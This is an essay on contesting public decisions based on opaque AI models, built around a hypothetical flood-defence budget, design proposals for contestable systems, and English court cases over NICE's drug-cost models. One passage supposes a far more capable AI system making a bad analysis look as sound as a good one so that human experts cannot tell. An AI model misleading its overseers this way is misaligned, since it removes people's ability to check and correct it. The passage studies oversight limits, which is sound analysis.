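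The minister still has all the usual obligations, because she took the decision on the flood budget herself, and an opaque analysis may prevent her from meeting them. But if opacity does harm only by causing officials to breach their duties, a government might repair much of the harm by disclosing what it can, hearing challenges and correcting mistakes. The duty to give reasons would be the hardest to meet, because the minister cannot give reasons that nobody has.

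### Good grounds in place of an explanation

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that the demand for explanation is a mistake. They hold that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and if the benefits and harms expected from its use have an acceptable ethical justification.

Babic and colleagues rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease, so he donates blood to get a free test. This explains what he did but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk. Babic and colleagues think that the normative reasons for a decision are what matter morally, and that tools meant to reveal a complex model's motivating reasons generally fail.

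They point out that doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, and that American appeals courts usually review whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without asking what really moved the judge. Understanding is not enough for trust either. If a clear formula for allocating organs marked down patients who drive red sports cars, people would trust it less once they understood it.

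Their main example is a queue for kidneys in which 50 older, sicker white patients occupy the first 50 places and 50 younger, healthier black patients occupy the rest. Explaining how the model ranked the patients would do little for the man in place 57. He is owed a justification, and it is hard to think of a good one. The example applies well to general policies, because the justification has to cover who gets what overall.

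This supports the case for contestability, since a forum can examine the case for a plan without looking inside the model. But a plan can have an excellent justification and still leave the town with no control over it, and on Pettit's account legitimacy depends on that control. Babic and colleagues also leave open how to balance competing moral theories, which the town and the coast might disagree about. Somebody has to settle that disagreement, and the contestability proposal at least gives people a way to contest the answer.

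Their comparisons are also weaker for flood defences than for medicine. Lazar considers a similar objection, that patients would rather have a treatment that works than one that doctors can explain. He replies that medicine has trials to measure what works, and that patients share interests with their doctors and have good reason to trust them. A government cannot run a fifty-year trial of a sea wall, and the town may have good reason to think that the minister's interests differ from its own. The comparison with appeals courts is further weakened because those courts generally accept the trial court's findings of fact, while much of the flood dispute is about the facts.

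### When the gap in ability is very large

A more sweeping argument is that people can't tell a good authority from a bad one even with the right information, which everyone so far has assumed is enough. People usually judge advisers more capable than themselves by indirect signs, such as whether the advice is consistent and whether other experts agree with it. If an AI system were far more capable than every human expert, those signs might stop working, because it could make a bad analysis look as consistent as a good one and no human expert would notice the difference.

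The public would then be like a small child whose parents are choosing a mortgage. The child can object and the parents can listen, but the objection is not really a judgment about the mortgage. A right to challenge decisions might likewise give people a hearing without enabling them to evaluate the authority they live under.

If the argument works, it undermines explanation as much as contestability, because people who could not tell a sound analysis from a bad one probably could not tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one. It therefore suggests that governments should not base binding policies on their AI systems at all, however well they explain them and however many appeals they allow.

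The best reply is that checking a conclusion often takes much less ability than reaching it. The staff of the National Hurricane Center can measure a forecast's errors even if none of them could have produced the forecast. People can also compare systems from different makers, although systems that learned from the same data may make the same mistakes. These replies are weakest for a single prediction about the distant future, because nobody can measure its error in time. Forecasting better than people also does not give a system the right to decide what the forecasts should be used for.

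### Testing the views on the flood plan

The residents of the inland town could challenge the data, how the number of deaths was inferred from the data, or the value weights. Only the value weights need to be justified by reasons that every citizen can follow.

Suppose they challenge the data because the official maps leave out a blocked culvert. A single resident can show this with photographs, and the coast's residents have good reason to check her claim. Lazar requires only that the government disclose which maps it used, and Lafont would not require most people to know anything about culverts. Justifiability requires a reliable analysis, and correcting the map helps make it reliable. The gap in ability hardly matters, since the system cannot account for a culvert that nobody has recorded. However, the photographs do not show that the error changed the recommendation. Somebody has to rerun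 the analysis with the culvert included to find that out.

The inference is harder because nobody in government can follow it. The plan would fail if legitimacy required every citizen to follow it. Lazar's demand for robustness is more practical because residents can ask how wrong the method would have to be before the decision changed.

In the simplified example, the money could save 10 lives in the town soon or 30 on the coast in about fifty years. If *r* is the yearly discount rate, the coast should get the money when the number of lives saved there, divided by (1 + *r*)⁵⁰, is greater than 10.

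| Discount rate | Lives on the coast that count the same as 10 in the town | Where the money should go if the forecast is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Coast |
| 1% | about 16 | Coast |
| 2% | about 27 | Coast |
| 3% | about 44 | Town |

At a rate of 1 per cent, the coast should get the money even if the sea wall would save only 17 lives, so the method could be badly wrong without changing the decision. At 2 per cent, the money should stay in the town if the wall would actually save 26 lives. A tribunal could use these margins to decide how much checking the method needs, and a competent citizen could understand the result.

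The margins help only if someone can estimate the likely size of the method's errors. If there is no record and no independent way to check, the reliability that Babic and colleagues require is missing, and the argument from unequal ability is at its strongest. Lafont's condition does not help either, since a system can share the residents' priorities and still misestimate the deaths.

The value weights present no such difficulty. In this example the coast should get the money if a life saved in fifty years counts for more than a third of a life saved now, which corresponds to a discount rate below about 2.2 per cent. Anyone can understand that question and have a view on it. If the system or its engineers choose the answer and nobody else knows what it is, the residents are deferring to them in the politically blind way. This would be true even if the system were better than people at ethics,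 because its answer would not become the residents' own just by being correct.

Given her theory, Lafont would welcome the deliberative poll on future lives that Pettit suggests if it helped the wider public form a view, but she would object if the government simply adopted the participants' answer. Participants in such polls often change their minds drastically, so the millions who did not take part would have no particular reason to expect the result to match what they think.

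Inference can't always be separated from values. Lazar notes that designing a computer system involves countless subtle value judgments, which people miss when they look only at the results. Suppose the developers trained the flood model to make its average error as small as possible. The model might then make large errors about a few streets of basement flats, because those streets barely affect the average. In choosing that training goal, the developers would have made a decision about whose safety matters, and it would be hidden in a method that nobody can follow.

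Residents do not need to follow the method to object to that decision. The government could tell them in plain words what the developers trained the model to minimise, and how large its errors are for different kinds of housing. If it cannot tell them even this, they cannot know whether that part of the plan reflects their priorities, and they have little basis for using their right to challenge it.

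## How AI systems can be built to be challenged

Whether a government can answer residents' questions depends partly on choices its engineers made years earlier. For example, if nobody kept the version of the flood model that produced the recommendation, a court can't have it run again. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what an AI system needs from the start so that people can challenge its conclusions.

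In 2017, Tad Hirsch and co-authors were among the first to design an AI system to be challenged. It evaluates how psychotherapists treat their patients, and the therapists were both its users and the people it assessed. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) summarises the design strategies that Hirsch's group proposed: testing the model to make it more accurate, making its results legible through explanations and confidence scores, training the users, and monitoring for systemic faults. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Almada proposed what he called contestability by design, in which a sample of the people affected would dispute the developers' choices before the system was in use. Kluttz, Vaccaro and colleagues added in *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems* (2019) that designing for challenge could reveal a system's hidden values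 and make the people subject to it more likely to see it as legitimate.

The usual focus on individuals extends beyond researchers. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on Australia's draft AI ethics framework, which made contestability one of its core principles. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals.

### Features of a system and practices of its builders

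*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) offers the fullest design framework. It sorts proposals from 19 papers into five features that a system should have and six practices for the people who build and oversee it.

Built-in safeguards limit what a system can do on its own. One option is a second automated system, outside the organisation's control, that processes the same case and sends it to a person if the two results differ. The inland town might then learn of a disagreement about the flood plan before any resident had objected. Another option is a set of rules that a computer can check. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30 per cent after a competitor went bankrupt. A checkable rule might require the airline to sell all its cheaper seats before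 offering more expensive ones. If a customer contested a fare, reviewers could compare the sales records with the rule without needing an explanation of the pricing algorithm.

A similar rule for the flood plan might require the same discount rate in every district. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best where regulations are clear and depend little on the outside world. The method would therefore catch an inconsistent discount rate much more easily than a bad forecast.

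Interactive control lets people correct or override a result, or add facts the system lacked. It is mainly for the officials who operate the system. A flood engineer could add the missing culvert to the system's data and see whether the recommendation changed, but the residents would probably have to persuade her to do it.

Alfrink and colleagues want explanations to cover much more than the inner workings of a model. An authority should tell people that it has made a decision, how they can contest it, and why it thinks the decision is a good one. It should also log the model's version, inputs and decision rules so that a reviewer can reproduce the result. If nobody can describe the rules, people may still be able to change the inputs and see how the output changes.

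Human review requires a person to reconsider a challenged decision. The reviewer needs the authority to change it and more information than the system supplied, and must listen to the challenger's arguments and answer them. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that existing appeals deal with one case at a time. They recommend letting groups obtain explanations together and suggest publicising appeals so that people can find others in the same position. Homeowners in the town might then discover that the same low ranking led to every refused grant, although they would still need a forum with the power to change the ranking.

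Tools for scrutiny are the easiest to extend to general policies, because they concern the whole system rather than a single decision. They include records of how developers built the system, figures on its performance, and accounts of its effects on different groups. A campaign group could use them to check whether the flood model serves the aims parliament set. If some of the material is confidential, the authority may be able to use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it.

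The six practices help challengers less directly.

| Practice | What it involves | What it could give the town's residents |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before development | Developers assess likely harms and settle who may contest what | A known route for a challenge, and an impact assessment to cite |
| Agonistic development | People with opposing interests argue over the data and the modelling | A say in the value weights and the training goal |
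| Quality assurance during development | Developers test the system on varied data and collect feedback in time to use it | A chance to report that forecasts are poor for basement flats |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Operators monitor the effects on individuals and communities, and learn from appeals | Figures showing whether errors fall mainly on one district |
| Risk mitigation | Operators and the public learn what the system does well and badly | Enough knowledge to recognise a doubtful forecast |
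| Third-party oversight | Public agencies and civil society groups inspect the system, including its confidential parts | An ally who can see what residents cannot |

Agonistic development seems especially useful for policies, since a discount rate is easier to debate before a particular town has lost money because of it. People would only have to agree on a procedure for settling disagreements about the rate. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a single consultation can turn into "participation theater", and that differences in power may leave some participants with little influence.

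They expect the framework to suit local government services, but they did not test it, and many of the papers it draws on also rest on untested proposals. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that such research pays too much attention to the features of systems. It gives more weight to people's motives, to whether an organisation's culture welcomes criticism, and to the option of rejecting AI altogether. The paper is based partly on its authors' work alongside developers of AI tools for the German police. If the town's residents objected to AI having any part in deciding whom to protect from floods, none of the five features would help them much.

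### Challenging a result that nobody can explain

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, considers what to do when nobody can explain how a system works. He distinguishes outward transparency, which is honesty about how people develop and use a system, from functional transparency, which concerns its inner workings. Any government can choose to provide outward transparency, but functional transparency may be impossible. In that case, he tentatively suggests making the system's outputs contestable instead. He rejects Marwala's view that an appeal requires an explanation, because a person can challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it.

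Walmsley describes three ways to build AI systems that can be challenged. A person can make the final decision and treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence among others. Developers can ask users during development whether the results seem accurate and fair. And engineers can treat a challenge as an error signal that the system learns from, much as a music service adjusts its suggestions when a listener dislikes a song.

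The minister already makes the final decision on the flood plan, and users could comment on a flood model as easily as on any other. But a flood-planning system could not learn from challenges as well as a music service can. Listeners correct a music service constantly, and each is the best judge of what she likes. A government may adopt only one flood plan in several years, and a successful challenge does not prove that the forecast was wrong. A system that learned from complaints could also come to favour the towns that complained most, and so acquire the bias towards organised groups that Pettit describes. Walmsley doubts that the music example extends easily to criminal sentencing, where the state and the defendant want different things.

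He also observes that unfair treatment of a whole group is easier to detect than unfair treatment of one person, because statistics can reveal it. This is encouraging for policies, since an auditor might find that the flood model's errors are larger in poor districts even without knowing why.

### When a decision is open to challenge

Walmsley does not say what evidence should persuade a reviewer to change a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to answer this with formal definitions, using a bank loan as their main example.

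Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is the one that matches *y*, so the bank should lend to exactly those people who would repay. But the bank cannot observe *y* in advance and has to rely on facts about the applicant, such as her income and debts. Call these facts *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with those facts will repay. The bank also chooses a threshold, τ, that the probability must exceed. The epistemically correct decision, meaning the one that the facts warrant, is then:

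*d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here 1 means that the bank should lend. In practice the bank does not know *p* and may hold the wrong facts. Its actual decision follows the same rule with the model's estimate, *p̂*, in place of *p*, and the facts on file, *x̃*, in place of *x*:

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from *y*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from *d*(*x*).

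Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.8. Ana's facts give her a 0.85 chance, but the model estimates 0.7, so the bank refuses her. Her refusal is epistemically contestable because the estimate is wrong. The bank also refuses Ben, whose chance is in fact 0.7, although he would have repaid. His refusal is contestable only in the normative sense, because the bank judged his facts correctly.

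Under both definitions, Ana can challenge the bank only by its own standards. She can say that it misjudged her chances, but not that its 0.8 threshold is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people may have good ethical objections to a threshold or a policy, but deliberately leave them aside.

For the flood plan, *y* could be 1 if spending the money on the coast would save more lives, after discounting, than spending it in the town. The threshold would be how sure the government needs to be before it moves the money. The discount rate is part of the definition of *y*, so the residents could not use this framework to contest it. Nobody will observe *y* either, because the government will carry out only one of the two plans, whereas a bank finds out whether its borrowers repay.

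### Why common explanations reveal only nearby errors

Computer scientists have several methods for describing how a model responds to a particular case. If the description conflicts with common sense, there may be an error. Freiesleben and colleagues show that for three popular methods, such a conflict proves only that there is an error somewhere near the case, even when common sense is right.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in the facts that would have reversed the decision. In an experiment with 1,000 German credit records, the researchers' model marked an applicant for refusal when he asked for 1,344 but would have marked him for approval if he had asked for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more should improve his chances. If both requests deserve the same answer, one answer must be wrong, but it could be the approval, in which case the refusal should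 stand.

Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME) fits a simple formula, with a weight for each fact, to the model's estimates for cases similar to the one in question. For the same applicant, the weight on loan size was positive, so a larger request raised his estimated chance of repaying, although one would expect the opposite. Some of the estimates must therefore be wrong, but a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. If the true probability of repayment is 0.6, the estimate is 0.8 and the threshold for lending is 0.5, the bank should lend either way.

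An Anchor is a set of conditions under which a model almost always gives the same result in similar cases. One of the credit models predicted default for all 83 training applicants who had a low rating for their current account and wanted a loan for longer than about 31 months. Suppose a lender thinks that a good savings rating is reason enough to approve a loan of that length. Ten of the 83 applicants had a good savings rating, so if the lender is right, the model misjudges people like them. This doesn't help an applicant with poor savings, because the error concerns other people. An applicant with good savings has a case, but she could make it from the lender's view without the Anchor.

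An error in a related case is stronger grounds for challenging a general policy than for challenging a decision about one person. A mistake about one applicant's loan is no reason to change the decision on another's. But the flood plan adds up forecasts for thousands of streets, so a mistake about any of them is a mistake in the plan. The residents still have to show that the mistake is large enough to change the recommendation.

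### Evidence that can justify reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can, by the decision maker's own standards, justify reversing a decision: incorrect inputs, neglected facts, and conflicting predictions from equally good models.

A decision is epistemically contestable if the recorded facts are wrong and the correct ones would reverse the result. Proving this assumes that the model is correct, which an authority can hardly deny while relying on it. To produce such proof, people need to see the recorded data and test how other values would change the result, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

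Overruling evidence consists of facts that the model does not use. For example, a student whose professor suspects her of cheating might produce her notes and early drafts. The suspicion may have been reasonable given the facts the detection system used, but wrong once the drafts are considered. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They prove that if predictions are as good as the facts allow, using more facts never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. This result holds on average and only for such ideal predictions, so it does not guarantee that a new fact will improve any particular decision.

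Suppose a harbour company on the coast has agreed to pay for its own sea wall. The flood model has no input for private walls, so the town's residents cannot rerun it to see what difference the wall makes. They have to argue by other means that public spending on the coast would now save fewer lives. Freiesleben and colleagues expect such disputes to end in negotiation. The two places are competing for the same money, and each has a motive to submit only the facts that help it, so the forum would need to hear from both.

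Conflicting predictions arise because engineers make many choices when they build a model. Some reflect knowledge of the subject, but others are conventions or arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the training. Models built with different choices can perform equally well overall and still disagree about a particular case, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If nobody has a good reason to prefer one of the models, the decision in that case depends on an arbitrary choice.

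Freiesleben and colleagues show how to use this disagreement to calculate a minimum probability of error. When models split between two answers, the probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong is at least as large as the smaller group's share of the models. This is because one of the two answers is right, so every model that gives the other answer is wrong, and those models make up at least the smaller share.

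### Twenty flood models that disagree

Suppose the government's engineers use the same data and selection process to build 20 flood models, all equally accurate on past floods. The minister relied on one of them, which ranked the coast above the town. The engineers run all 20 and find that 14 produce the same ranking and 6 reverse it, so the smaller share is 0.3. The proof requires only two possible answers, so it applies to ranking two places as well as to a loan decision.

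A resident who understands none of the models can still conclude that this way of building them produces a wrong ranking an estimated 30 per cent of the time or more, and that the evidence, as the engineers have used it, does not settle which place should come first. She can ask why the minister preferred one model to the six that disagree with it. If the minister has no answer, the model's recommendation is a poor reason for moving 80 million, and the minister needs a different reason to do so.

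The 30 per cent figure is the minimum error rate of the process that produced the models, not the chance that the town deserves the money. If the 6 dissenting models are right, the actual error rate is 70 per cent. The resident cannot tell which models are right by counting them, because all 20 learned from the same records. If those records miss deaths in basement flats, all 20 may be wrong in the same way. Had all 20 agreed, the calculated minimum would have been zero, but they could still have been wrong.

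The calculation also assumes that the inputs are correct, so the engineers would have to add the culvert first. Twenty models are a small sample, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that favours the town runs from about 12 to 54 per cent. Models that are equally accurate on past floods may also differ in how accurately they predict floods fifty years from now.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the discount rate. Suppose all the models forecast that the money would save 10 lives in the town. Six of them forecast that it would save 20 to 26 lives on the coast in fifty years, and the other 14 forecast 28 to 36.

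| Discount rate | Lives on the coast that count the same as 10 in the town | Models that favour the town | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 16 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| 2% | about 27 | 6 of 20 | 0.3 |
| 3% | about 44 | 20 of 20 | 0 |

If the government uses a rate of 2 per cent, the residents have good reason to question the choice of model. At 1 per cent, that choice makes no difference, and they would do better to challenge the rate itself.

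A real flood budget would rank many places, not two. By the same reasoning, the minimum error rate is then one minus the largest share of models that give the same ranking. If no more than 5 of the 20 models give the same complete ranking of 40 towns, at least 75 per cent of the models are wrong. Some of them may be wrong only about the order of two towns that would get no money anyway, so for policies it is more useful to count how many models would change a particular spending decision.

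Whoever chooses the models can also influence the result. A government could pick 20 that are nearly identical, and a challenger could keep building models until six gave the result she wanted. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the models at random from all the plausible, accurate ones, without regard to the case in dispute.

### Enough evidence to reopen a decision, or to reverse it

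In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to change the decision. Their account of contestability requires only the triggering standard, and disagreement from six out of 20 models would seem to meet it.

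It is much less clear that they meet the overturn standard. Freiesleben and colleagues say that predictive multiplicity can justify a reversal, but giving the town the money would mean following the 6 models rather than the 14. A bank that gives an applicant the benefit of the doubt bears the risk itself, whereas if the government does the same for the town, the people on the coast bear the risk. So when the decision is a policy, reviewing it or dividing the money seems a more natural response than reversing it.

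Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as giving a person information she can use to demand that an authority revoke a decision about her. They have in mind a layperson and, for simplicity, a fully automated decision. They treat whether an authority should use a model for a whole population as a separate question, which they call justification. Most of the dispute over the flood plan would fall under justification, which requires developers and authorities to show that a model is reliable, whereas someone contesting a decision about herself has to find the error. On this view, the government should have looked for dissenting models before the residents asked.

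That would be an advantage for the town, but it has a drawback. In Huang and Grote's account, experts establish that a model is reliable and the public is assured that they have done so. If residents got only this assurance, they would have no control over the decision in Pettit's sense. Alfrink and colleagues' wider definition, which covers the whole life of a system, fits the proposal better because under it people can dispute the model as well as its results.

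Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactual explanations, for a different reason. Many counterfactuals can be true of one decision, and the authority may choose which to reveal. A rejected job applicant might learn that another year of experience would have got him an interview, but not that being white would have done so too. Checking every combination of suspect characteristics is laborious, since 10 characteristics with one alternative value each give 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, combinations to try.

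One proposal is to let people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model, with a case worker to help them choose. The limit is partly for privacy, since repeated questions can expose sensitive data. River levels are not private, so a government could allow far more questions about a town's flood plan, unless the model belongs to a company that wants to protect its secrets. A campaign group with a hydrologist could help the whole town choose its questions.

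### Building a decision out of arguments

Another approach is to build the decision from arguments that people can read and challenge. In computational argumentation, a network shows which arguments attack or support which others. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026), Kampik, Yin and colleagues study networks in which every argument has an initial strength. A formula then calculates each argument's final strength from the arguments that attack or support it.

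Suppose the claim that the money should go to the coast starts with a strength of 0.8. Under one simple formula, an attack multiplies the strength of its target by one minus its own strength. The residents attack the claim by arguing that the forecast undercounts deaths in basement flats. Their argument has a strength of 0.5, so the claim falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The flood agency then attacks the residents' argument with an audit that found no undercount. This attack has a strength of 0.6, so the residents' argument falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, and the claim recovers to 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64.

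Kampik and colleagues work backwards from a desired result to the changes in initial strengths that would produce it. Suppose the plan stands as long as the claim's strength stays above 0.5. To defeat the plan by strengthening only their own argument, the residents would have to raise that argument's initial strength from 0.5 to about 0.94. If they left their argument as it is, they would have to cast enough doubt on the audit to reduce its initial strength from 0.6 to 0.25.

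*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that a language model suggest arguments and the links between them, that a separate formal program work out which arguments are acceptable, and that people inspect and revise the result. When this network of arguments determines the decision, people who read it see the grounds for the decision. An explanation written afterwards may not reflect those grounds. The language model can still leave out a good argument, so people need to be able to add their own.

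Earlier systems of this kind, such as the argumentative language models that Freedman and co-authors introduced in 2025, answer only yes-or-no questions, and people can correct them only one case at a time. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) removes both restrictions. Its experiments include recommending treatments for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. People can contest the general pattern of argument as well as its use for one patient. Of these designs, this one comes closest to letting people contest a policy. If the residents corrected a general argument about basement flats, the correction would apply to every town.

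*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that several models, built from different sources and styles of reasoning, debate competing hypotheses. The minister would receive the evidence for and against both the coast and the town instead of a single recommendation. This is a position paper that sets out a research agenda, so it is still unknown how well such debates would work.

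Argumentation does not make an opaque forecast clearer. If nobody can follow the flood model, its forecast of 30 lives enters the network as a single argument, with no account of how the model produced it. Somebody also has to choose the arguments' initial strengths, and a resident who accepts the formula may still dispute all of them. The method seems better suited to the questions that surround a forecast, such as how much weight it deserves and how much future lives should count.

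### What these designs leave unsolved for policies

Design research has so far tested its ideas mainly on problems narrower than a public budget. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) notes that the field has focused on contesting designs or outputs within specific domains, such as online content moderation. The more recent experiments used credit records and cancer treatments, which also concern one person at a time.

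Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, take Australian administrative law as a model for AI appeals. They point out that reviewing single decisions may not reveal a systemic problem, which an ombudsman or an audit is better placed to find. Australian law also requires people to have standing to appeal, for example because a decision affected them. The designers of an AI appeal system would have to decide whether to set a similar limit, and whether people may contest only the result or also the training data and the decision rules. For the flood plan, limiting appeals to people already affected could exclude everyone who will live on the coast in fifty years.

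Value weights remain the largest gap in these designs. Agonistic development lets people argue about the weights early on, and an argument network can display them, but none of the designs tests whether the weights are acceptable. For example, if the residents think 2 per cent is the wrong discount rate, running more flood models will not prove them right.

Even on questions of fact, somebody has to produce the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that decision makers often have little incentive to help people challenge them, and they do not settle who should supply the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict. A small town probably can't pay for 20 flood models, and a minister who fears losing has reason not to build them. European data protection law gives people a right to contest decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing, and Freiesleben and colleagues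 argue that this right may already entitle them to much of the evidence. The flood plan is a minister's decision about a region, so the residents would need another legal right to the evidence.

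## What a challenger must be given

English law on fair consultation has given challengers this kind of right. The leading case was about dementia drugs. As with the flood plan, a public body had used a computer model to decide how to spend a limited budget, and the people who lost out wanted to test the model.

### A model that outsiders could read but not run

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England and Wales on which treatments are worth their cost. Health authorities must normally pay for a treatment NICE recommends, and doctors have strong reason not to prescribe one it rejects. NICE measures value by the cost of each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit that combines length and quality of life. At the time, it generally accepted treatments costing up to about £20,000 per QALY and seldom accepted any above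 £30,000.

One of the drugs it assessed was donepezil, which Eisai and Pfizer sold for Alzheimer's disease. A research centre in Southampton built an economic model to predict the drug's costs and benefits, and NICE staff later amended it. According to the amended model, treating a patient with mild disease cost about £3,900 more than care without the drug and added 0.061 QALYs, the equivalent of about three weeks in full health. That is roughly £64,000 per QALY, so NICE recommended donepezil only for moderate disease.

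NICE let the organisations it consulted read the model but not run it. Eisai asked for an executable model, a copy it could run with different inputs and assumptions to see how the cost per QALY changed. The High Court refused this request in 2007 because Eisai could already comment on the information it had, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008).

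Lord Justice Richards accepted that fairness does not require a public body to disclose everything significant, because what is fair depends on the circumstances. But here the model was central to the decision, and Eisai could not test its reliability without running it. NICE pointed out that it had already disclosed a remarkable amount. Richards replied that this "cuts both ways", because that openness also showed how important the exercise was.

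NICE gave two reasons for withholding the executable model. The first was confidentiality, but the health secretary had commissioned and paid for the work under a contract with the centre's university that imposed no duty of confidentiality. Nothing showed that the centre would have refused permission if NICE had pressed for it. The second was that releasing the model could add two or three months to the process, which Richards thought mattered little because the process was already long. LAG's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, a summary for lawyers, draws the general rule that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh fairness.

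The court ordered NICE to give the executable model to every organisation it was consulting, not just Eisai, and gave them 42 days to comment, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* (2008). NICE also had to pay the costs of Eisai's appeal and 60 per cent of its High Court costs. After the House of Lords declined to hear the case, NICE accepted that it must release executable models to consultees on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

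This case concerned a general policy, unlike most cases about contesting automated decisions. NICE was setting guidance for every patient with the disease, and nobody had to show an error in a particular patient's treatment.

### What running the model changed

NICE released the model in November 2008, and five organisations sent comments, including Eisai and the Alzheimer's Society, a charity. NICE asked a unit at the University of Sheffield to assess them. Longworth and Wailoo (2009), in *Donepezil, Rivastigmine, Galantamine and Memantine for the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease*, agreed that the model contained four mistakes:

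- It treated the rate at which patients moved into full-time care as if it were a probability.
- It drew patients' ages and other known characteristics at random, as if doctors could not know them.
- It left the first six months of treatment out of the discounting of future costs and benefits.
- It calculated one benefit of the drug from the number of untreated patients who stayed out of full-time care, when it should have used the number of treated patients.

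Correcting all four had a mixed effect.

| Drug and stage of disease | Cost per QALY before | Cost per QALY after, depending on age |
|---|---|---|
| Donepezil, mild | £63,749 | £51,660 to £77,464 |
| Donepezil, moderate | £31,550 | about £28,600 to £41,000 |
| Galantamine, mild | £59,108 | about £48,600 to £71,400 |

The drugs still cost far too much in mild disease to meet NICE's usual standard. In moderate disease, the corrected figure for some ages was well above £30,000, so the challenge could have weakened the case for treating patients already entitled to donepezil.

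In June 2009 NICE left its guidance essentially unchanged. Its chief executive, Andrew Dillon, said the corrections were too small to make the drugs good value in mild disease, according to Pharmafile's *NICE defies pressure and keeps restrictions on Alzheimer's* (2009). Eisai and Pfizer had submitted a rival model in which early treatment saved money, and complained that NICE had not used it. The Alzheimer's Society still thought NICE's model was fundamentally flawed. The guidance was still the same in September, according to BioCentury's *Aricept donepezil regulatory update* (2009).

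The exercise changed so little partly because NICE had limited what the Sheffield unit could consider. Longworth and Wailoo were to judge whether the model matched the description NICE's committee had received. They could not question assumptions the committee had already accepted. Under the same limits, a review of the flood model could not question the discount rate.

The assumptions mattered much more than the four mistakes. *Evolution of a cost-utility model of donepezil for Alzheimer's disease* (2013) describes how researchers changed the original model step by step to address its known limitations. Donepezil went from costing £81,000 per QALY to saving money, mainly because estimates of its net cost per patient ranged from an extra £3,000 to a saving of £600. NICE (2011) extended its recommendation to mild disease, citing further clinical trials and better information about the costs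 of living with the disease. Scrip's *NICE U-turn on Alzheimer's guidance* also gives the new economic model as a main reason.

It is hard to say how much the court case contributed to that reversal. When NICE confirmed the old guidance in 2009, it promised a full review, but in 2011 it credited the new evidence for the change. Patients with mild disease waited almost three years after Eisai's victory for the reversal.

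The case also shows that being able to run a model helps a challenger less when nobody can follow its method. The Alzheimer's Society could trace one of the mistakes to a specific cell of the model. A flood model that learned its forecasts from data has no such cell, so residents who ran it could find odd results but couldn't trace them to a faulty step.

### When somebody else owns the data

The Southampton centre had no legal right to keep its model secret. The High Court faced a harder conflict in *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009). Servier sold strontium ranelate, a drug that reduces the risk of fractures in women with osteoporosis. NICE recommended it only for certain women who could not take a cheaper drug. The model behind this guidance predicted a woman's risk of fracture using equations that their owner, Professor John Kanis, had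 supplied on condition that they remain secret.

NICE did not even let Servier read the model, because a reader could have worked out the equations from its results. The committee that made the recommendation had not seen the model either.

NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, argued that promises of confidentiality benefit the public. If NICE refused all confidential material, its guidance would ignore important evidence about new drugs, and if it broke its promises, nobody would give it such evidence again. Mr Justice Holman agreed that NICE could not simply break its promises, but he limited when it could make them. NICE must normally disclose the executable model and the data behind it. It may promise confidentiality only in exceptional cases, when the material is important enough and NICE has tried hard enough to obtain permission to disclose it. The promise must be as narrow as possible,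 and NICE must keep taking reasonable steps to obtain permission after making it.

NICE lost because it had not taken those steps. In February 2008 Kanis agreed in principle to make his equations available and offered to meet Dillon to discuss terms. Dillon asked a colleague to telephone Kanis instead, then sent a letter that never arrived. In May, without having met Kanis, he ended the correspondence with the words "Your position is, finally, made clear." The judge thought NICE had made only a token effort so that it could claim to have done its duty. Kanis told the court he was willing to let a limited number of people see the equations if they signed undertakings to keep them secret.

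Holman told NICE to negotiate with Kanis so that every consultee could have the model, the equations and the data on suitable terms. He also warned that "no one should gain false hope from this judgment", because the guidance might stay the same.

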